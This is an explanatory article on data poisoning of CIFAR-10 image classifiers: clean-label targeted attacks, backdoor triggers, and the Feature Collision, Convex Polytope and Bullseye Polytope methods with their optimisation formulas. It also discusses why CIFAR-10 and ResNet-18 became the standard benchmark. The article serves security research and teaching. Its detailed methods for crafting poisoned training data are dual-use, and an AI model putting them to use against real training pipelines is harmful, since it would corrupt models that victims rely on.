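# Data poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers and the benchmark attacks used to compare them

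## What a poisoning attack on an image classifier is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples or adds new ones so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen. An image classifier assigns each picture to a class, such as "frog" or "plane", from a fixed list. In an attack on a classifier, each training picture that the attacker alters or adds is called a poison. Most research on these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a small public collection of labelled photographs in ten classes.

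The attack is plausible because people who train classifiers rarely take the photographs themselves. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Open Images, a dataset of about 9 million pictures from the web, many from unknown sources. It also cites a survey of 28 organisations, which feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes one who leaves altered images online and waits for a data-collection program to pick them up.

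Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a frog as a plane. The photograph is the target image, and "plane", the wrong label the attacker wants, is the attacker's class. The person or company that trains the classifier is the victim, and the classifier trained on the poisoned data is the victim model.

### How a classifier learns from its data

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into one score per class through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and predicts the class with the highest score. The multipliers are the network's weights, and training means finding good values for them.

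The search needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. A frog photograph to which the network assigns a 90% probability of "frog" has a loss of about 0.1. At 1% the loss is 4.6. From-scratch training starts with random weights and repeats one step thousands of times. The victim takes a small batch of images, often 128, and computes the gradient of their loss, which is a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew. Every weight then moves a little way against the gradient:

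$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Every training image contributes to the gradient, so an attacker who supplies a few of the images can slightly influence how the weights change.

The layers before the last one condense the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A small network that Shafahi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 computes 193 features per image. The last layer is linear, which means that for each class it multiplies every feature by its own weight, adds up the results and adds an offset. A toy example from a Stanford (2025) lecture uses the four input numbers 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "dog" class has the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the offset 3.2, so its score is 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship"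 also scores well below "dog", so the prediction is "dog".

This has a simple geometry. The features of an image are the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are features. If $f$ is that point, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset of a class, the scores for frog and plane are equal wherever

$$(w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{plane}})\cdot f + (b_{\text{frog}} - b_{\text{plane}}) = 0$$

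and this equation describes a flat surface, or hyperplane. On one side frog scores higher than plane, and on the other side lower. Johnson (2019), in lecture slides from the University of Michigan, pictures a linear classifier as a set of hyperplanes that carve up a high-dimensional space, each class having its own region. The frog photograph therefore becomes a "plane" in one of two ways. Either the boundary moves past its point, or the earlier layers change so that its point lands on the other side of the boundary. Poisons can cause both.

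### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

The attacker wants to choose small changes to a few training images so that the model which results from training on them gets the frog wrong. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. With a single target image $x^t$, the attacker's class $y^{\text{adv}}$, and $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reads:

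$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part describes ordinary training, in which the victim looks for weights $\theta$ that give the network $F$ a low average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training images, including those to which the attacker has added a perturbation $\Delta_i$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the perturbations so that the resulting weights give a low loss on the frog photograph with the label "plane". The attacker doesn't alter the frog photograph, so the perturbations affect its classification only through the weights.

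The set $\mathcal{C}$ holds the limits on the attacker. The first is the poison budget $P$, the number of images the attacker may alter. Papers also express it as a share of the training set, so 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the size of the training set affects an attack even when the share stays fixed, so a percentage alone does not describe a budget. The second limit is the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, the most that any colour value in a poison may differ from the same value in its base image, the clean picture it was made from. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers often write this bound as 8/255.

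Researchers first solved problems of this form for much simpler models. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, whereas earlier poisoning work had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors. In their example runs, which used 100 training images to teach the classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, one crafted, mislabelled image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

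The same approach is impractical for a deep network. To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how changing each of its pixels would affect the attacker's loss. Finding this out by trial and error would take too long, because 500 CIFAR-10 poisons contain about 1.5 million colour values and testing a change to each one would take a separate training run. For support vector machines, the attacker can calculate these effects instead, because the best weights satisfy known equations, and differentiating these equations shows how the weights shift when a training point moves. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain why this method fails for neural networks. It requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight, which takes memory proportional to the square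 of the number of weights and time proportional to its cube. ResNet-18, the network in most CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million weights, so the matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. The equations also hold only if training has reached an exact optimum, and deep network training normally stops before that point.

The alternative is to treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate backwards through every step. Doing this directly requires storing the weights from each step. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the storage by running a shortened training procedure in reverse and recomputing the earlier weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) uses a different approximation that looks only a few training steps ahead. According to Geiping and colleagues, that attack takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10, whereas a single victim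 model in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues trains for 200 epochs.

More recent work has weakened the claim that an exact calculation is out of reach, by showing that it is possible on a small scale with a lot of compute. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save a small number of checkpoints and replay the stretches of training between them, so the memory required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They used this method to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and cut overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The conditions favoured the attack, since training lasted only 12 epochs and no bound $\varepsilon$ kept the poisons close to their originals. Each round of improvement took several training runs. Ordinary training also often produced infinite gradients, so they had to modify the network first, though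 the finished poisons still lowered the accuracy of an unmodified network to 82.6%. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 replace the nested problem with one that takes less compute and that the attacker can solve on a surrogate model, a network of the attacker's own.

### What the attacker changes, and when

The simplest way to make the classifier mistake the frog for a plane is to add the frog photograph to the training set with the label "plane". A deep network can fit almost any training data, so it will learn this example too. But anyone who looks at the added photograph will see that it is mislabelled. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the method also fails when other people or an outside process assign the labels, because the attacker then can't control them.

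A clean-label attack gets around both obstacles because its poisons keep labels that a human inspector would call correct. The attacker takes photographs of planes as base images, shifts their colour values within the bound and leaves them labelled "plane". An inspector sees slightly noisy planes. After training on them, the network classifies the frog photograph as a plane, although that photograph was never in the training set. This is a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen, unaltered test image. The network still classifies other frogs correctly, so its accuracy on ordinary test images, called clean accuracy, hardly changes and the victim gets no warning. Schwarzschild and colleagues call such attacks triggerless.

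A backdoor attack works on any image to which the attacker adds a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a simple version modelled on the early BadNets attack. This version stamps a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images and changes their labels to one fixed class. In the frog case, the attacker would stamp the square on pictures of frogs, cats and trucks and label them all "plane", so the network learns to associate the square with planes. The attacker can then add the square to any frog photograph, including one taken after training, and the network will classify it as a plane. Without the square, the network still classifies the photograph as a frog.

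Those poisons are mislabelled, but a backdoor can have clean labels too. The attacker then alters only pictures of planes, which keep their correct label. This is harder because the network can recognise the planes by their wings and the sky behind them, so it can reach a low loss without using the square. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), as is usual in this setting, the attacker cannot change the labels, loss function, network or training schedule, and can influence the weights only through the pictures.

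The choice between the two kinds of attack depends on what the attacker can access. A targeted attack needs no access to the model's input after training, but the attacker must choose the frog photograph before training. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose test images later but has to alter each one. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not consider the number of images an essential difference, since a triggerless attack could also target a whole collection. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, adds a third category, indiscriminate or availability attacks, which raise the model's error rate on test images in general.

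Researchers measure attack success rate differently for targeted and backdoor attacks. For a targeted attack, it is the share of trials in which the model assigns the target image to the attacker's chosen class. Each trial uses a fresh set of poisons and a newly trained model, so 100 trials require 100 training runs. For a backdoor attack, it is usually the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and one trained model can be tested on thousands of them. The same success rate can rest on very different amounts of evidence in the two cases.

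### How the victim trains, and what the attacker knows

Everything so far has assumed from-scratch training, in which the victim starts with random weights and learns all of them from the poisoned data. Many victims save effort through transfer learning. They take a network already trained on other data and either train only a new last layer on their own pictures or briefly continue training the whole network, which is called fine-tuning. If only the last layer changes, the features of every image stay fixed, so the attacker can work out in advance where the frog photograph lies in feature space and only has to get the boundary to move. In from-scratch training, the features depend on the poisoned data, and Geiping and colleagues report that attacks designed for nearly fixed features are much less effective there. Cinà and colleagues also describe victims who hand the entire training process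 to an outsider, which gives an attacker in that position control over far more than the data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's weights, which is realistic when the victim builds on a well-known public network. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither. When the victim trains from scratch, a strict white-box attack is impossible because the victim's final weights don't exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. Geiping and colleagues therefore assume a gray-box attacker who does not know the victim's random starting weights, the order of the images, or the random crops and flips that victims usually apply to them. Such an attacker makes the poisons on a surrogate model and relies on them to transfer,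 meaning to work on a different network. Cinà and colleagues use only the white-box and black-box categories, and count attacks through a surrogate as black-box even when the attacker knows part of the victim's system.

### Poisoning and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a test image that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the frog case, the attacker would leave the training data alone, wait for the victim to deploy the classifier, and then adjust the pixels of the frog photograph until the classifier predicted "plane". Security researchers call this evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists it separately from targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning.

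The mathematics is much easier. Because the weights are already fixed, the inner problem disappears and a single optimisation remains:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t + \delta,\, \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is now added to the frog photograph itself, and the condition under the minimum again limits the change in each colour value to $\varepsilon$. An attacker who has the model, or can send it pictures, also learns immediately whether the attempt worked, whereas a poisoner must choose the poisons before the victim model is trained.

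Poisoning is useful to an attacker who cannot alter the inputs a model will classify. Shafahi and colleagues give two examples. One is a face recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the camera's picture. The other is a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send its own messages to people whose mail ends up in the filter's training data. A backdoor attack falls between poisoning and test-time attacks because it requires access to the training data and, later, to the test image.

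## Why CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 became the standard test

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The standard split uses 50,000 for training, or 5,000 per class, and 10,000 for testing. The dataset was published in 2009 and is named after the Canadian Institute For Advanced Research. Its pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of small images from the web, and students were paid to label them.

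ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers that have weights. Most of these layers slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each part matches each filter. Each pair of layers adds its output to its input, so the pair only has to learn a correction, which makes a deep network easier to train. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that ResNet-18 classifies 95% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The high accuracy on CIFAR-10 is convenient for poisoning experiments because when a network makes few ordinary mistakes, there is little doubt about which mistakes the attack caused.

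There are three reasons to test attacks on CIFAR-10. Training on it takes little compute, its sister dataset CIFAR-100 allows a fair test of transfer learning, and researchers tested the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, so later attacks need CIFAR-10 results for comparison.

### The cost of a new victim for every trial

Because every trial of a targeted attack on from-scratch training needs its own victim, the success rate is an estimate from a limited number of yes-or-no results. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $N$ independent trials, the standard error of the estimate is

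$$E = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. Halving the error requires training four times as many networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that early papers ran 30 trials per experiment for one well-known attack, 50 for another, and only 10 on CIFAR-10 for a third. They chose 100 for their own benchmark, which they call a compromise between thoroughness and practicality. Even 100 trials per attack do not reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one, because the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 7 points.

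The benchmark trains victims of three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2) for 200 epochs each. To measure one attack, the number of times a network must process a training image is

$$100 \text{ trials} \times 3 \text{ architectures} \times 200 \text{ epochs} \times 50{,}000 \text{ images} = 3 \text{ billion}$$

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and a common training schedule lasts 90 epochs. The same trials would take

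$$100 \times 3 \times 90 \times 1.3 \text{ million} \approx 35 \text{ billion}$$

ImageNet images usually measure 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. The computation per image grows by much less, because the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 shrinks the picture to a 56 by 56 grid in its first steps. The usual CIFAR-10 version keeps the full 32 by 32, so most of the computation on an ImageNet image covers only about three times as many positions. With ResNet-18, the comparison takes roughly 35 times as much computation on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Experiments that occupy a set of machines for one week on CIFAR-10 would occupy them for about eight months on ImageNet. That is the time for a single attack, and the benchmark compares six attacks on victim models trained from scratch, which takes 1,800 training runs.

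Making the poisons also takes time. In *MetaPoison*, 500 poisons for one target image take about 6 hours on one graphics processor, so 100 independent trials would need 25 days before any victim started training. To save time, *MetaPoison* makes poisons for only ten target images per class pair and trains six victims on each set. The 60 results are not independent trials, because the success rate also varies from one target image to another. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose images are somewhat larger than CIFAR-10's, Schwarzschild and colleagues cut the from-scratch test to 25 trials so that researchers with modest resources could run it.

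The need to limit computation best explains the choice of CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for targeted attacks on victims that train from scratch, and explains it much less well in other settings. When the victim retrains only the last layer, each trial takes little computation even with large photographs. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 such trials on ImageNet pictures of dogs and fish, using 1,801 training images each time and a network that others had already trained. Backdoor experiments also need fewer networks, since each network yields thousands of test results.

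Attacks also take less computing time than they used to. The method of Geiping and colleagues needs one pre-trained network and roughly as much computing time as one epoch of training, which allowed them to attack networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Training the victim still takes as long as before, so making poisons faster does little to increase the number of trials.

Low computing requirements also explain only why researchers would choose a small dataset. Street View House Numbers, a set of photographed digits, has images of the same size but is much less popular in poisoning research. The other two premises are needed to help explain why researchers settled on CIFAR-10 in particular.

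### CIFAR-100 as a partner for transfer learning

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, note that companies often use transfer learning when they lack enough labelled images to train a good network. This means reusing a network that was trained on other data.

The early experiments did not match this description. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, then continued training it on CIFAR-10 with the poisons added. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues that the benchmark re-creates, the victim's 50 images per class also come from the original training data. The network had already been trained on clean versions of the victim's images, so in effect the attacker could tamper with the data only for the last stage of training.

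CIFAR-100 is well suited to pretraining networks for CIFAR-10. It has 100 classes with 600 images each, and its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but belong to different classes. A network trained on it needs only a new last layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then froze them and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. A training set this small is realistic for transfer learning, because a network trained from scratch on 2,500 images would generalise poorly.

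This premise is a weaker reason to use CIFAR-10 than it seems. Researchers can get the same separation by splitting the classes of almost any large dataset in half. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with TinyImageNet, training networks on the first 100 classes and the new last layer on the rest. The CIFAR pair is also an easy case of transfer, because both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images and share an image size and a general look. When a company adapts a public ImageNet network to its own product photographs or medical scans, the new images differ more from the original training data.

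### From a small AlexNet to ResNet-18

Researchers have tested clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 since *Poison Frogs!* in 2018. Shafahi and colleagues chose the dataset and a small network to keep running times short, because measuring the attacks meant retraining the whole network hundreds of times. The network was a scaled-down version of AlexNet, which was known for its success on ImageNet in 2012. It fitted its training images perfectly but classified only 74.5% of the test images correctly. The best networks had exceeded 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2017, so this one was far less accurate than any a practitioner would have deployed.

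Others then adopted the dataset but not the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created one of the main CIFAR-10 experiments for each of four attacks, which later sections explain:

| Attack | Victim network | Poisons | Bound ε | Victim's training on the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (2018) | AlexNet variant | 50 | none | all layers, 20 more epochs |
| Clean-Label Backdoor (2018) | narrow ResNet | 500 | 16 | from scratch |
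| Convex Polytope (2019) | ResNet-18 | 5 | 25.5 | last layer only, 50 images per class |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor (2019) | another AlexNet variant | 800 | 16 | last layer only, all of CIFAR-10 |

This table shows the main problem with assuming that a shared dataset makes attacks comparable. All four attacks used CIFAR-10, but their success rates could not be compared because the number of poisons ranged from 5 to 800 and the victim models were trained in different ways.

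To compare its attack with the one from *Poison Frogs!*, *MetaPoison* (2020) copied the earlier paper's conditions as closely as possible, including the AlexNet-like network and the two class pairs, dogs with birds and frogs with planes. It then tested victims trained from scratch and kept the same class pairs "for consistency", after checking that they were representative of all possible pairs. There was still no standard network at that point. *MetaPoison* used a network with six convolutional layers, borrowed from research on another problem, as its default victim, and also tested the deeper ResNet20 and VGG13.

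ResNet-18 became the reference when Schwarzschild and colleagues standardised the tests later that year. They objected that AlexNet variants and narrow ResNets are not widely used and that a realistic victim would be unlikely to choose them. Success rates also change considerably with the architecture. Their benchmark therefore gives the attacker a trained ResNet-18 for making the poisons, and uses ResNet-18 and two other well-known networks as victims. Geiping and colleagues immediately used the benchmark to compare their attack with earlier ones, before turning to ImageNet. ResNet-18 suited the field because it was a more credible victim than the small networks used before it and still needed little enough compute to be trained hundreds of times.

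### How common the choice is now

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack whose trigger makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly lighter and slightly darker. Its default victim is ResNet-18, which reaches about 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Following the same reasoning as earlier work, the paper uses CIFAR-10 as the main benchmark for testing the attack against defences because most existing defences support it. An attack paper has to show results against published defences, and the software for those defences often comes ready to run on CIFAR-10, so each new paper gives later researchers another reason to use the dataset.

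Their experiments also show that support by existing defences is a good reason to include CIFAR-10, but not to test on it alone. They repeated the tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and six of the seven defences in their main comparison ran there too. The seventh, PoisonSpot, tracks how individual training images influence the network's weights. It used more than 100 gigabytes of memory even on CIFAR-10, and the researchers did not have the resources to run it on the larger pictures.

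Other recent papers vary this setup slightly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) proposes a backdoor defence, uses ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 as its baseline, and tests three other networks on the same dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) pairs CIFAR-10 with a smaller, 16-layer residual network, uses ResNet-18 for a German traffic sign dataset, and reports ImageNet results in an appendix. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with ResNet-18 as one of six victim networks.

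The best evidence of how widespread the habit is comes from *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which catalogued 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an older set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset and the ResNet family the most common type of network. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of network. Abad and colleagues warn that defences may become overfitted to these narrow conditions. Their count covers only backdoor defences, so it is indirect evidence about targeted attacks, though the two fields share datasets, software and many researchers.

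Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in their own experiments, but not CIFAR-10. Their 2,798 runs took a little over 170 days of computing time, an average of about an hour and a half each. For backdoor research, at least, computing time no longer rules out larger images.

CIFAR-10 is also popular outside poisoning research. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) surveys model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the answers. CIFAR-10 was the most popular dataset, with 38 papers, ahead of MNIST with 21 and CIFAR-100 with 8. Researchers in that field have no earlier poisoning results to match, which suggests that CIFAR-10 is popular largely because it is small, familiar and easy to obtain.

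## Attacks in feature space: Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope replace the nested optimisation problem with a geometric one. The attacker places the poisons' features on or around those of the target image, so that a last layer that puts the poisons in the attacker's class also puts the target there. This avoids having to predict how training will change each of the victim's weights. The attacks suit transfer learning because the reused network's features change little or not at all.

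### What a linear last layer cannot separate

Suppose again that the target is a frog photograph and the attacker's class is "plane". Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, and $s(\phi)$ for the plane score minus the frog score, which is positive on the plane side of the boundary. Now suppose that the target's features are a weighted average of the features of $k$ poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$, with weights $c_j$ that are zero or more and add up to 1. Because $s$ is linear,

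$$s(\phi(x^t)) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, s(\phi(p_j))$$

If the victim's last layer classifies every poison as a plane, every $s(\phi(p_j))$ is positive, and so is their weighted average. The same calculation works against every other class, so the last layer must classify the frog photograph as a plane too. The set of all weighted averages of the poisons' features is called their convex hull. For two points it is the line segment between them, for three a triangle, and in general a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides.

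Zhu and colleagues proved that no point outside the hull has this guarantee. If the target lies outside, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the line segment between the target and the nearest point of the hull separates the target from all the poisons. At least one linear classifier therefore labels the poisons as the attacker wants and still classifies the target correctly. The attack may work anyway, because the victim's trained last layer may be a different classifier.

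The guarantee also fails if the victim's last layer does not fit the poisons. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational" victim who trains until the network fits all its data, since accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. They chose the training settings in their experiments to make the victims do this. The poisons must also surround the target in the victim's feature space, and an attacker who makes them on a surrogate model cannot be sure that they will.

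### Feature Collision

The attack from *Poison Frogs!* uses the simplest arrangement, which puts a poison's features on top of the target's. Starting from a base image $x$, the attacker of Shafahi and colleagues solves

$$p = \arg\min_{z} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi(x^t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|z - x\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's. The second is the squared distance between the colour values of the poison and those of its base image, and minimising it keeps the poison looking like a plane. The constant $\beta$ balances the two terms. The computation alternates between a gradient step that brings the poison's features closer to the target's and a step that pulls the poison back towards the base image. The formula sets no limit on the change in any single colour value. Shafahi and colleagues also tested a version that drops the second term and clips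 each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the base image.

A network trained on clean data would classify the finished poison as a frog, because it has the features of a frog. But the poison is labeled "plane", so the victim's training shifts the boundary until the poison is on the plane side. The target has almost the same features, so it ends up on that side too.

The dog and fish experiment used 2,048 features per image from the Inception-v3 network, and a single poison succeeded in every trial. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.5% by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, which estimates how each training image influences a prediction, succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task. Feature Collision still succeeded in 100% of trials when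 changes to the poison image were bounded at $\varepsilon = 2$, which is too small to see.

These conditions helped the attacker a great deal. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit almost any set of labels, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. The size of the photographs probably mattered too. Inception-v3 normally takes 299×299-pixel images, which gives the attacker about 130 colour values to adjust for each feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and ResNet-18 computes 512 features, so the attacker has only six values per feature.

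Feature Collision has done much worse on CIFAR-10 under a pixel bound. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used it with 500 poisons against ResNet-18 victims in white-box transfer learning. Without any defence, it succeeded in 15% of trials at $\varepsilon = 8$, 25% at 16 and 35% at 22. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so its standard error is around 10 points.

The attack also forces every feature of the poison to match the target, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on one picture. The optimisation often meets them by making the target visible in the poison. When Zhu and colleagues used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, the fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost the whole fish in another. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) reran the *Poison Frogs!* experiment on 50 pairs of classes, and the target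 was again visible in the poisons.

The other weakness is that a collision in one network's feature space is usually not a collision in another's. An attacker who does not know the victim's network can try to make $k$ poisons collide with the target in $m$ surrogate networks at once, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(p_j) - \phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

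where $\phi^{(i)}$ gives the features in surrogate $i$. The division prevents a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Zhu and colleagues built this version as a baseline, and it multiplies the number of constraints on each picture by the number of surrogates.

### Convex Polytope

Convex Polytope asks for less. The poisons may lie far from the target as long as some weighted average of their features equals the target's features. Zhu and colleagues solve

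$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c^{(i)}_j \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

subject to $c^{(i)}_j \ge 0$, $\sum_j c^{(i)}_j = 1$ and $\|p_j - x_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x_j$ is the base image of poison $j$. The numerator is the squared distance between the target and the weighted average. Each surrogate has its own weights $c^{(i)}$, so the target may sit in a different part of the hull in each network. The attack repeats three steps up to 4,000 times. It finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the poisons, and clips them to within $\varepsilon$ of their base images.

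Zhu and colleagues expected Convex Polytope's looser requirements to help on unfamiliar networks. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the target is within a small distance $\rho$ of where the attacker wants it. Feature Collision then requires the target to be within $\rho$ of one of the poisons, while Convex Polytope allows it to be within $\rho$ of any point in their convex hull, which is a larger region. To imitate a wider range of networks, Convex Polytope also uses dropout, which switches off random units of each surrogate at every step and scales up the rest.

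In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and the victim's new last layer on 500 others, 50 per class. Unlike in the benchmark's re-creation, the two sets did not overlap. For each of 50 frog pictures, the attacker turned five ship pictures into poisons, with $\varepsilon = 25.5$, to make the victim classify the frog as a ship. The attacker used 18 surrogates, from six architectures with three dropout rates each. The eight victims were new networks of those six architectures, which is a gray-box test, and of two architectures that the attacker had not used, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

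The Feature Collision baseline exceeded a 50% success rate on no victim model, whereas Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the two attacks faced different limits, a pixel bound for Convex Polytope and a looser distance penalty for Feature Collision. But a looser limit should have favoured Feature Collision.

Convex Polytope is also very slow. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the attack took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons for one target with 18 surrogates, and that about 15 of those hours went to the search for weights. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left the attack out of its experiments because a single attempt took more than an hour on recent hardware, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope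 and 40 for Feature Collision.

### Bullseye Polytope

Convex Polytope has another flaw. As soon as the target reaches the edge of the hull, the distance in the objective is zero and the attack has no reason to move the target further in. Aghakhani and colleagues remove the search for weights and set each of them to $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p_j - x_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

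This loss reaches zero only when the target is at the mean of the poisons, the centre of the hull.

A network with only two features shows the difference. Let the target be at (2, 2). Poisons at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6) form a triangle with the target on one corner. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give an average of exactly (2, 2), so Convex Polytope has nothing left to improve. The mean of these poisons is about (3.3, 3.3), however, so Bullseye Polytope would keep moving them. Poisons at (0, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 4) satisfy it, because their mean is

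$$\left(\tfrac{0+4+2}{3},\; \tfrac{1+1+4}{3}\right) = (2, 2)$$

Suppose the victim's network differs slightly from the surrogate and puts the target at (1.5, 1.5) but leaves the poisons where they were. Every point in the triangle that had the target at its corner has both coordinates at 2 or above, so the target is now outside it. A last layer that predicts "plane" whenever the two features sum to more than 3.5 fits all three poisons, whose sums are 4, 8 and 8. The target's sum is 3, so the victim still classifies it as a frog.

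The centred triangle still contains the target, since

$$(1.5,\, 1.5) = \tfrac{13}{24}(0,1) + \tfrac{7}{24}(4,1) + \tfrac{4}{24}(2,4)$$

and all three weights are positive. Every last layer that fits these poisons therefore classifies the target as a plane. The target could have moved by up to 1 unit in any direction without leaving this triangle.

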